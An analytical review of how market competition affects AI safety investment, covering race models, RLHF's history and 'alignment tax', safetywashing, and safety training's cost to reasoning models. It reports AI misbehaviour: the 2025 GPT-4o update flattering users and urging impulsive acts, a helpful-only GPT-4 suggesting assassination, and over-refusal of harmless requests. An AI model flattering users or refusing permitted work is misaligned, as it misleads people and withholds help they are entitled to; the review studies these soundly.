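Some evidence suggests that people behave like the model's laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, and all participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently, but the result suggests that the pressure on a laggard doesn't depend on the exact calculations economists assume.

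Jensen's summary favors discounts that depend on what a developer does, such as cheaper computing for those who pass a safety audit, over simple changes in price. When *c* = 1 and *g* = 4 in the two-developer game, a discount worth more than 2 would persuade both developers to adopt the measure, just as a fine would. Somebody would have to pay for the discount, whereas a fine that everyone avoids costs nothing beyond the inspections.

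### When rivals hold back together

In the two-developer game, *a* depends only on a developer's own choice, but the most serious accidents may come from whichever company is furthest ahead. In that case, a company that slows down alone does not remove the danger.

Suppose the saving of 3 arrives only if both developers adopt, and *c* and *g* are both 1. If both adopt, each earns 2, and neither wants to drop out, because it would then earn only 1. If neither adopts, neither wants to start, because a developer that adopts alone loses 2. Each will adopt if it is confident that the other will. A mandate can provide that confidence, and it needs little enforcement, because a developer that expects its rival to comply is better off complying too.

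*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each company continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for both to race forever.

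In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model companies that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. They call it pacing when companies hold back to let safety research catch up. In the model, companies race when the danger from outrunning safety research is low, pace themselves when it is high, and may do either in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest systems until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

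The measure with *c* = 1 and *g* = 4 shows why it matters how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose the developers face the same choice every quarter, each adopts for as long as the other does, and each values a dollar next quarter at 90 cents today. Adopting forever is worth 20 to each of them. A developer who secretly drops the measure earns 4 a quarter instead of 2 until its rival notices, and nothing after that. Cheating is worth 18.7 if the rival takes six quarters to notice. At seven quarters it is worth 20.9, which is more than adopting forever, so the developers no longer have a reason to keep the measure.

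Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made their race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot respond when they see how careful a rival is. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models can respond, which makes information useful. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers assume that the two companies know how large the risk is. A company that thought the risk negligible would keep racing, and its rival would have little reason to stop.

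Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyses a race between three AI companies, each of which decides how much of its computing goes into making more capable models. Faster progress improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three companies' prospects. Each company considers only its own share of that loss. When each chooses its own pace, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and they face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

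The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the common limit, companies spend just 0.06% of their computing on research, which is close to a complete halt, and the model leaves out what they earn from customers in the meantime. These figures don't forecast anything, but the comparisons between policies are still informative:

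| Policy in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three companies race | 75% |
| One company slows to the common limit and the others respond | 57% |
| All three must spend 25% of computing on safety instead of 5%, with no limit on research | 54% |
| All three observe a common limit on research | 6% |
| All three must spend 25% on safety and observe a common limit | 4% |

When one company slows down, its rivals cut research from 50% of their computing to 35%, and its restraint achieves about a quarter of what the common limit does. Under the rule on safety spending, companies move computing from customers to research, which rises from 50% to 75% and cancels part of the rule's benefit. A mandate for one precaution can therefore increase competition in areas the mandate doesn't cover.

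Gan applied the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, better safety work under the accord could lower the risk, but each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

It is not clear from the model whether the prize or the externality does more to speed companies up. If the prize stops depending on speed while each company still ignores the losses it causes the others, 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit closes. If companies already take those losses fully into account, the same change closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

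### Markets in which safety wins customers

In all of these models, a developer that takes precautions loses ground to its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an ordinary market in which precautions can help a company gain ground. One company provides an AI model, and several competing firms build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

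The agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others, and it ignores what its rivals lose when it decides how much to spend. In the two-developer game, this means that *g* is negative, because sales move towards the adopter. With *a* = 3, *c* = 5 and *g* = −3, each developer adopts a measure that costs more than it saves, to win or keep customers, and both end up 2 worse off than if neither had adopted. Competition blocked a worthwhile measure when *g* was 4, but here it leads both developers to adopt one that makes them worse off, although people outside the industry may well benefit.

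The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, *m*, on how similar their products are, from γ = 0 (unrelated) to γ = 1 (identical), and on β, which here describes how fast accidents become rarer with more safety data. It follows from Tsoy's formulas that each firm spends

((2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ))^(1/(1 + β))

times as much as would be best for the industry as a whole, provided that the provider has left the firms something to improve. With five firms, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, this is about one and a half times as much.

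Competition also has an opposing effect. When a firm has more rivals, it earns less profit and makes fewer sales, so it saves less by preventing accidents. For the same values of γ and β, each of five firms spends about 17% less than each of two firms would, even though the five overspend by the industry's standard.

The provider may spend too little on safety because its safety training improves every agency's chatbot, but it is paid only through the fees it negotiates with each agency separately. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay more for a safer model, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so. A legal minimum for the agencies has no effect if they already exceed it, as with the measure whose *c* and *g* are both 1. A higher minimum raises safety spending, but one that is too strict may lead firms to give up using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy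 assumed perfect enforcement throughout.

Tsoy also assumed that extra safety data never makes an AI model less useful, so additional safety work carries no performance tax. The theoretical model covers only errors that developers can make steadily rarer with more data, such as toxic language or bad advice, and excludes catastrophes.

### Why the models disagree

Competition makes Tsoy's travel agencies more careful and Armstrong and colleagues' teams less careful, although both act in their own interest. The models differ in who bears the harm from an accident. A travel agency bears the harm from its own chatbot's mistakes. In the race, a disaster harms every team equally, so a careful team that loses the race gains nothing from its care. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race that falls between these two models. Developers who skip safety move faster and avoid its cost, as in Armstrong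 and colleagues' model, but they bear the risk alone.

The models also differ in what customers can see. People notice when a chatbot gives them wrong advice and may switch to another. Hardly anyone can tell which chatbot is more likely to help a stranger make a nerve agent, and the customers who notice the extra refusals tend to be people with harmless questions, such as chemistry students. Small accidents also happen often enough for a company to learn what they cost, but a catastrophe may happen only once, after the company that caused it has already won its customers.

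All of these conditions can apply to one company at once. Competition may push a developer to fix embarrassing mistakes quickly and, in the same month, to cut short its testing for rare disasters. A safety measure that rivals skip puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only when it makes the product slower, less useful or later to market. A measure that customers never notice lowers the developer's profits without helping its rivals much, and one that customers value can help the developer. The second premise is therefore true of some safety measures and false of others, so a general claim that competition is good or bad for safety is not very useful.

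### Harms that are hard to trace

The lower *a* is, the less it takes for competition to prevent adoption, and *a* can be far smaller than the harm a measure prevents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, identifies diffuse, delayed or hard-to-trace harms as a market failure. Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a million people $20 each. Almost nobody would sue over $20, so a measure that prevented the entire $20 million loss would save the developer very little. If a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, investigators may never find out which chatbot it was. And if the harm appears five years later, the managers who skipped the precaution may have left the company.

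Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to others, which raises *a*, but only when somebody can connect the harm to that developer. A requirement to test a model before release does not depend on this, because an inspector can check compliance before anyone is hurt. But the government has to know in advance which tests are worth requiring.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that a developer that delays a release to do more safety work can lose market share to its rivals. In the two-developer game, a delay raises *g*, most of all when a rival has a similar model almost ready. Evenly matched developers therefore have the strongest reason not to wait, although companies do sometimes delay releases for safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements,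 so *F* was still zero for most precautions.

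## Can a safety technique pay for itself?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best evidence that companies adopt profitable safety measures voluntarily. It began as alignment research, and within a few years the leading AI companies were using it to build their chatbots, though no government required them to.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, and explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they judged best. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with such expensive human judgements. Christiano wanted to show that it could work, so that researchers would take an interest in what he saw as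 the deeper difficulty, that people can't always tell whether an action is good. The first experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. In 2019 a team at OpenAI completed its first RLHF project with language models.

### What the early experiments found

Anthropic's researchers started with a method much simpler than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They tried to get this behavior from ordinary pretrained models by placing a 4,600-word text before each question. Two of the researchers had written the text without much care, as 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the models began to act like the assistant.

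The researchers tried this on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). On two coding tests, the added text improved the scores of the 13 billion and 52 billion parameter models but lowered those of the smaller models, which it seemed to confuse. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every size. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment work might still carry an alignment tax.

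OpenAI used the more intensive kind of safety technique to make InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank its models' answers. GPT-3 learned first from the examples and then, through RLHF, from the rankings.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the researchers showed GPT-3 examples of instructions and good responses. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required it to use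 only the text supplied (21% of the time against 41%).

RLHF lowered the model's scores on some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To reduce this alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues continued some of the model's original training, in which it predicted ordinary text, while they applied RLHF. This recovered most of the lost performance, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before. The model overtook GPT-3 on one of the benchmarks but remained behind on reading comprehension and translation.

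The two stages of training took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the extra computing was less than 2%. This figure leaves out the contractors' pay, the experimental runs and the researchers' time, all of which Leike included in his estimate of 5–20%. Ouyang and colleagues had set out to avoid an alignment tax, and they presented RLHF as a technique with a low one.

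InstructGPT was trained mainly to be useful, and during training the contractors had instructions to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported the first large test of training for harmlessness as well. It used two sets of human judgements. For one set, people asked a model for help and chose the better of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful of the two, so that the model could learn what to avoid.

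The effect of this training again depended on model size. Models below about 10 billion parameters scored lower on a wide range of tests, a loss that Bai and colleagues called a "severe" alignment tax. When questions came without worked examples, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher than the same models before the training. When questions came with examples, they scored about the same. Models already specialized in computer code became better at programming. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training.

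They cautioned that the human judgements came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones. But the difference between small and large models also shows how easily developers can misjudge an alignment tax. A company that tried RLHF only on small, cheap models in 2021 would have found that it made them perform worse, and might have decided against using it.

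In July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called RLHF a key component of the most advanced language models, with examples from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The InstructGPT paper had come out only sixteen months earlier, which is quick for a technique that needs a trained workforce and a good deal of engineering. In the two-developer game, RLHF has a negative *g* because customers move towards the company that adopts it, so even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt it.

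### Negative taxes and windfalls

The best outcome markovial and Dakara had described was "no tax", in which an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* proposes that alignment could make a system more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which it supposes the big AI companies adopted because they needed it to compete, and probably not out of concern about human extinction. The ideal technique would remove the danger of extinction and improve AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

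Even with a negative tax, a developer using RLHF can trade some safety for more performance, or the reverse. The post argues that a better technique improves all the available combinations, so the developer can have more of both than before. It concedes that its examples are weak compared with the ideal and that robust techniques of this kind did not yet exist.

One of those examples was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2024, which did about four times as well as its predecessor on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The post credited this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way. The post's other ideas are more speculative, such as building AI systems that treat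 other people's interests as part of their own goals.

An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI and also to increase its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. In this scheme, an alignment tax is an investment that helps with alignment but reduces profits over the same period. A safeguard that costs $5 million now and saves $50 million in three years is therefore a tax, even though it makes money overall. This definition may suit start-ups well, since a company that plans a month or two ahead will not wait three years for its money.

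Advocates of windfalls also stress that companies can adopt only the techniques they know about. A start-up that finds a profitable safety technique has a reason to keep it secret. Researchers can therefore increase adoption by finding and publicizing such techniques, even if they don't make any technique cheaper.

The makers of Elicit, an AI research assistant, promote the idea and offer their product as an example. Elicit divides a research task into small steps that people can check. Its customers pay for accuracy, so its makers have no separate safety budget to cut. This works because the customers suffer from the mistakes. The same incentive wouldn't prevent misuse, since a customer who wants help with a nerve agent would also pay for accuracy.

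Whether a technique counts as a windfall also depends on what else the money could have bought. Suppose a company spends $10 million on an alignment technique that brings in $30 million. If spending the same $10 million on a larger model would have brought in $40 million, choosing the technique leaves the company $10 million worse off. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* made this point and concluded that alignment work can carry a positive tax even when it improves the model.

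RLHF passed this harder test in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that it did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They judged that investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the kinds of tasks their customers had.

### Training for usefulness and training for safety

A company that tells its RLHF raters to reward only helpfulness gets a helpful-only model, the stricter baseline for measuring the drawbacks of refusals. Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* doubted that this training would harm a model's abilities and thought it would probably improve them, since users complain about refusals. If so, RLHF is profitable as a whole, but its safety part is not.

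Whether a safety technique pays for itself can depend on which model it is compared with. Suppose a pretrained model would earn its developer $10 million a year, a helpful-only model $100 million, and a model trained to be helpful and harmless $95 million, because its refusals annoy some customers. Compared with the pretrained model, alignment training adds $85 million a year. Compared with the helpful-only model, harmlessness costs $5 million a year, however much the helpfulness training earns.

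The post replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its underlying pretrained model, a difference that goes far beyond whether the model uses rude words. This is true, but it shows that RLHF as a whole is worth having, and the commenter had asked about one part of it.

Bai and colleagues' results support the commenter on the main point. Scoring models trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of harmlessness, and vice versa. Earlier in the project, the team had put too much weight on harmlessness, and their models recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which "greatly limited" their usefulness. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of prompts that asked for help, so developers can adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

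The conflict caused fewer problems for larger models. Their scoring models did well on both kinds of judgement at once and were less sensitive to the mixture of training data, perhaps because they were better at distinguishing dangerous requests from reasonable ones. The $5 million cost in the example might therefore shrink as models improve, though not to zero.

Developers have their own reasons to pay some of that cost. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early helpful-only version of GPT-4, found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination to slow AI progress. Bai and colleagues found that users could provoke helpful-only models into harmful answers far more easily than models also trained to be harmless. If harmlessness training costs $5 million in lost customers but prevents scandals and lawsuits that would cost $8 million on average, a company that cares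 only about profit will do the training.

The same company will stop once further training costs more than it saves. It has little to gain from training against a rare misuse that is hard to trace, such as a skilled chemist getting help to make a weapon. The wide use of RLHF is therefore good evidence that developers will pay for usefulness and for some protection against embarrassment, but much weaker evidence about whether they will pay to prevent rare disasters.

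### Whether safe AI becomes easier to build

Even if a technique makes a model both safer and more useful, dangerous AI may still be easier to build than safe AI. A third commenter on the same post distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building safe and dangerous transformative AI. Alignment work can make models more useful on average while that difference remains large.

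For instance, suppose it would take 10 years to build a dangerous system and 15 to build a safe one, and a technique cuts two years from both. It has a negative tax, since developers are better off using it, but a project that wants a safe system still needs five years more than a reckless one. To close the gap, the technique would have to help the safe project more than the reckless one. The post's writers accepted the distinction and said they were interested only in techniques that would make the safe route the better choice for anyone trying to build the most capable AI.

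Another critic argued that RLHF makes the problem worse because it hides failures. It trains a model to avoid actions that people recognize as bad. If the model does something harmful that looks fine, people reward it and may come to trust it more. On this view, RLHF has a large alignment tax even if it makes money, because researchers stop noticing problems they still have to solve. The post's writers replied that current models would be worse without RLHF, since they would give instructions for making anthrax to anyone who asked.

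The two sides were talking about different dangers. A company selling a chatbot worries about harmful answers that people can recognize, and RLHF clearly reduces these. The critic was worried about systems whose harmful actions people could not recognize. Christiano had considered a similar complaint and was unconvinced. He argued that researchers can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the failures, and that companies without RLHF would cover up the same problems with cruder methods.

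### What people's approval measures

RLHF trains a model to win approval, so developers often use approval to measure alignment too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such measures provide any information about safety. It defines safetywashing as misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances.

"Safetywashing" combined the results of 12 standard tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chatbot models. It then ranked the models by this score and by various safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's answers match human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On MT-Bench, another AI model judges the answers, and its judgments are meant to match human preferences.

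| Comparison across chatbot models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and capability | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena and capability | 62.1% |
| One capability test and another, on average | 67.5% |

Scores on the preference benchmarks correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the capability tests correlated with one another. They also correlated with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues reported the objection that alignment to human preferences, as developers practice it, is really "business alignment", because the preferences concern tasks such as writing code and summarizing documents.

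These correlations do not show that RLHF has no effect of its own. Ouyang and colleagues found that a small model with RLHF could beat a model a hundred times its size without it. Nearly all chatbots have some training of this kind, so the more capable ones tend to win the votes. A high correlation is also not bad in itself. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm if misused.

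Ren and colleagues recommend defining AI safety research as work on goals that researchers can measurably separate from general improvements in capability. By that standard, a technique that improved safety and capability equally would not count as safety research, even though it is close to what advocates of a negative tax are looking for. The disagreement matters for adoption because companies will pursue general capability anyway. They will get any safety benefit that comes with it without anyone persuading them, and the spread of that benefit does not show how they would treat a precaution that did not improve the product.

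On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that increased approval but reduced safety. The new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence on the chatbot. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

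Part of the cause was that OpenAI's update added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this and the other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". People click thumbs-up for many good reasons, but they also like to hear that they are right. In a passage quoted by the software blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI also said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery.

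*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that OpenAI released the update because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give the new version to some users and the old one to others. Delaying the update to check it for flattery would have been an easy precaution, but it would also have meant keeping a version that users liked less, as far as OpenAI could tell from its tests.

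The reversal came quickly because the flattery was so obvious that users complained. Competition for customers helped safety here only after first working against it. A milder version that agreed with people slightly too often, without embarrassing anyone, might have passed the same tests and stayed in use. The first signal OpenAI received was a click made seconds after reading an answer, and the company said in the statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

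OpenAI's main reward signal had been restraining the flattery, so this one incident doesn't prove that RLHF makes models flatter people. It shows that the result of RLHF depends on whose approval a developer counts and what it asks them to judge. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, and their larger models became more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues foresaw the commercial difficulty in 2022, noting that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

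### Whether useful safety work speeds up AI

If a safety technique makes AI more profitable, it may attract investment that speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Critics have long made this objection to RLHF research, and Christiano answered it in his 2023 defense of that work. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it unhelpful, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

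He also thought that holding back useful techniques could lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then come more abruptly when they realized their mistake. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, so a delay in the early years would be worth less than it seems. He made a "wild guess" that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

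His main critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and the critic believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved in other ways, and that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to use at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

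Christiano had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models: text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on good example answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. The critic countered with the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. He believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Somebody else pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when users try to provoke it.

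Their estimates moved closer once they agreed on what to count. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Neither had measured anything. Bringing powerful AI forward by a few weeks might be reasonable for a technique that saved safety researchers a year.

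The two positions also affect the argument that profitable safety measures spread by themselves. If the critic is right, RLHF was essential to the first AI product to reach a mass market, so companies had an overwhelming reason to adopt it, which also drew in more competitors. If Christiano is right, RLHF added little revenue when companies first adopted it, and they might have done almost as well with cruder training. It would then have spread less because of profit than because it was inexpensive and people at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to work on it.

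Another commenter was harsher, arguing that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway for commercial reasons, alignment researchers achieved nothing by developing it first, and if companies would not have, the researchers made AI more dangerous by making it more capable. Christiano rejected both claims. He said that developing something earlier and in a different way matters even if somebody else would eventually have developed it, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

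## What safety training costs in reasoning ability

RLHF lowered early language models' scores on reading and translation tests, but customers still preferred the results. A loss of ability matters more in reasoning models, because customers are paying for the ability that safety training can weaken. Safety training cut these models' accuracy by more than half in some experiments, but by almost nothing in others that used different training methods.

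### How the damage happens

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights. Training it to refuse harmful requests changes these weights and can disturb abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports forgetting in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion weights. In the paper's version of RLHF, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model chose the best, and the first model then trained on those answers. As its alignment scores rose, it became steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its answers to common-sense questions improved at first and then got worse.

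Ouyang and colleagues had reduced forgetting by continuing some of the model's original training during RLHF. Lin and colleagues tried a version of this with up to four times as much original text as RLHF data, but even that was only about 0.01% of the text the model had first learned from. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF was simpler and did better on two of three benchmarks.

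Lin and colleagues then improved the method by using different proportions in different layers of the model. On Zephyr-7B-β, another open model, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and human-preference scores did not fall. They acknowledged that the method did not remove the whole tax.

Safety training can also teach a model writing habits that harm its reasoning. If a thousand training examples each contain one line of thought followed by a refusal, the model may write one line of thought about a mathematics problem that needs three pages. Longer examples can also cause trouble if another model or a person wrote them, because imitating them moves the model away from the style of reasoning in which it learned to solve problems.

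### Losses in open reasoning models

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measure the tax by comparing a reasoning model's average score on harmless problems, such as mathematics and coding, with its score just before safety training. Their formula allows a tax of zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as the loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. This definition assumes that the tax is never zero, which is what researchers are trying to determine.

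In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of reasoning ability in s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that other researchers had built by training Alibaba's Qwen model on worked solutions. They trained it further on a thousand safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every harmful question is followed by the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the examples include long reasoning before the response.

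Three tests measured the model's reasoning in competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science. To test safety, the model was sent 1,000 harmful requests, and another model counted its harmful answers.

| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
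| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight high-end chips, so a developer who counted only computing costs would have thought it almost free.

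Huang and colleagues found that SafeChain lowered the science score of LIMO32B, a third reasoning model built from Qwen, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model lost accuracy without becoming safer, so the loss came from the training method rather than from any gain in safety. This suggests that the trade-off between safety and reasoning is avoidable, although Huang and colleagues concluded that it seemed unavoidable.

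A model can also produce fewer harmful answers because it has become less competent. When Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word, it worked out the right one. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but could no longer find the word.

### Training examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea that safety training harms reasoning because its examples are unlike the model's own writing. Before the safety training, they asked the model to rewrite the reasoning and the refusal in each example in its own words. If a rewrite exceeded a length limit or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model on these examples in the usual way.

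Their main experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model Huang and colleagues had tested, and four reasoning tests. With the DirectRefusal examples, the results were:

| s1.1-7B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 55.1% | |
| After plain safety training | 18.5% | 1.2% | 39.3 points |
| After training on rewritten examples | 48.7% | 1.9% | 9.1 points |

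The model answered about 58 of 100 reasoning questions correctly before safety training, 19 after the plain version of the training, and 49 after the improved version, which used rewritten examples. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 551 before training, 12 after the plain version, and 19 after the improved one. Rewriting the examples therefore preserved about 30 correct answers per 100 questions but added seven harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff, though one worried about very rare disasters might want to know what those seven answers were.

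Xie and colleagues report this improvement as "+30.2%", but the figure is in percentage points. Accuracy rose from 18.5% to 48.7%, a relative increase of 163%. Their other main figure, +21.2% on the R1-ACT examples, is also in points, from 21.1% to 42.3%. Both figures compare the new method with plain safety training, so they do not show the remaining tax, which was 9.1 points with DirectRefusal and 15.5 with R1-ACT. On a third set, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points of a 17.1-point loss.

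The rewriting experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. When Xie and colleagues increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the model's answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to those it had given before. But every DirectRefusal example contains the same one-line thought, so rewriting probably made the examples more varied as well as more familiar, and either change could have helped.

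One run came close to having no alignment tax. Xie and colleagues used QLoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all of the model's weights. With rewritten examples, reasoning accuracy went from 57.8% to 59.2%, while harmful answers fell from 55.1% to 4.7%. With the original examples, the same method left the model as unsafe as before. This was a single run on a small model, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition of the alignment tax that makes a loss of reasoning ability inevitable.

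### The cost in refused requests

The safety tax on reasoning does not include over-refusal, one of the most annoying effects of safety training. Xie and colleagues gave their models harmless requests from XSTest, a test for models that refuse too readily. The original s1.1-7B answered all of them. After plain training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, it answered about half.

Training on ten examples cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 55.1% to 5.7%, but the model refused about half of the harmless requests. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to recognize harmful requests and that the training merely activates it. The over-refusal shows that ten examples don't teach the model to apply this knowledge precisely. Models trained on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests with helpful answers, answered 81% of the XSTest requests, compared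 with 44% for those trained on ten harmful examples from the same set.

When a model refuses a harmless request, the customer gets no benefit from its reasoning ability. Developers can reduce this over-refusal by collecting better training examples, which takes staff time.

### Protecting reasoning during safety training

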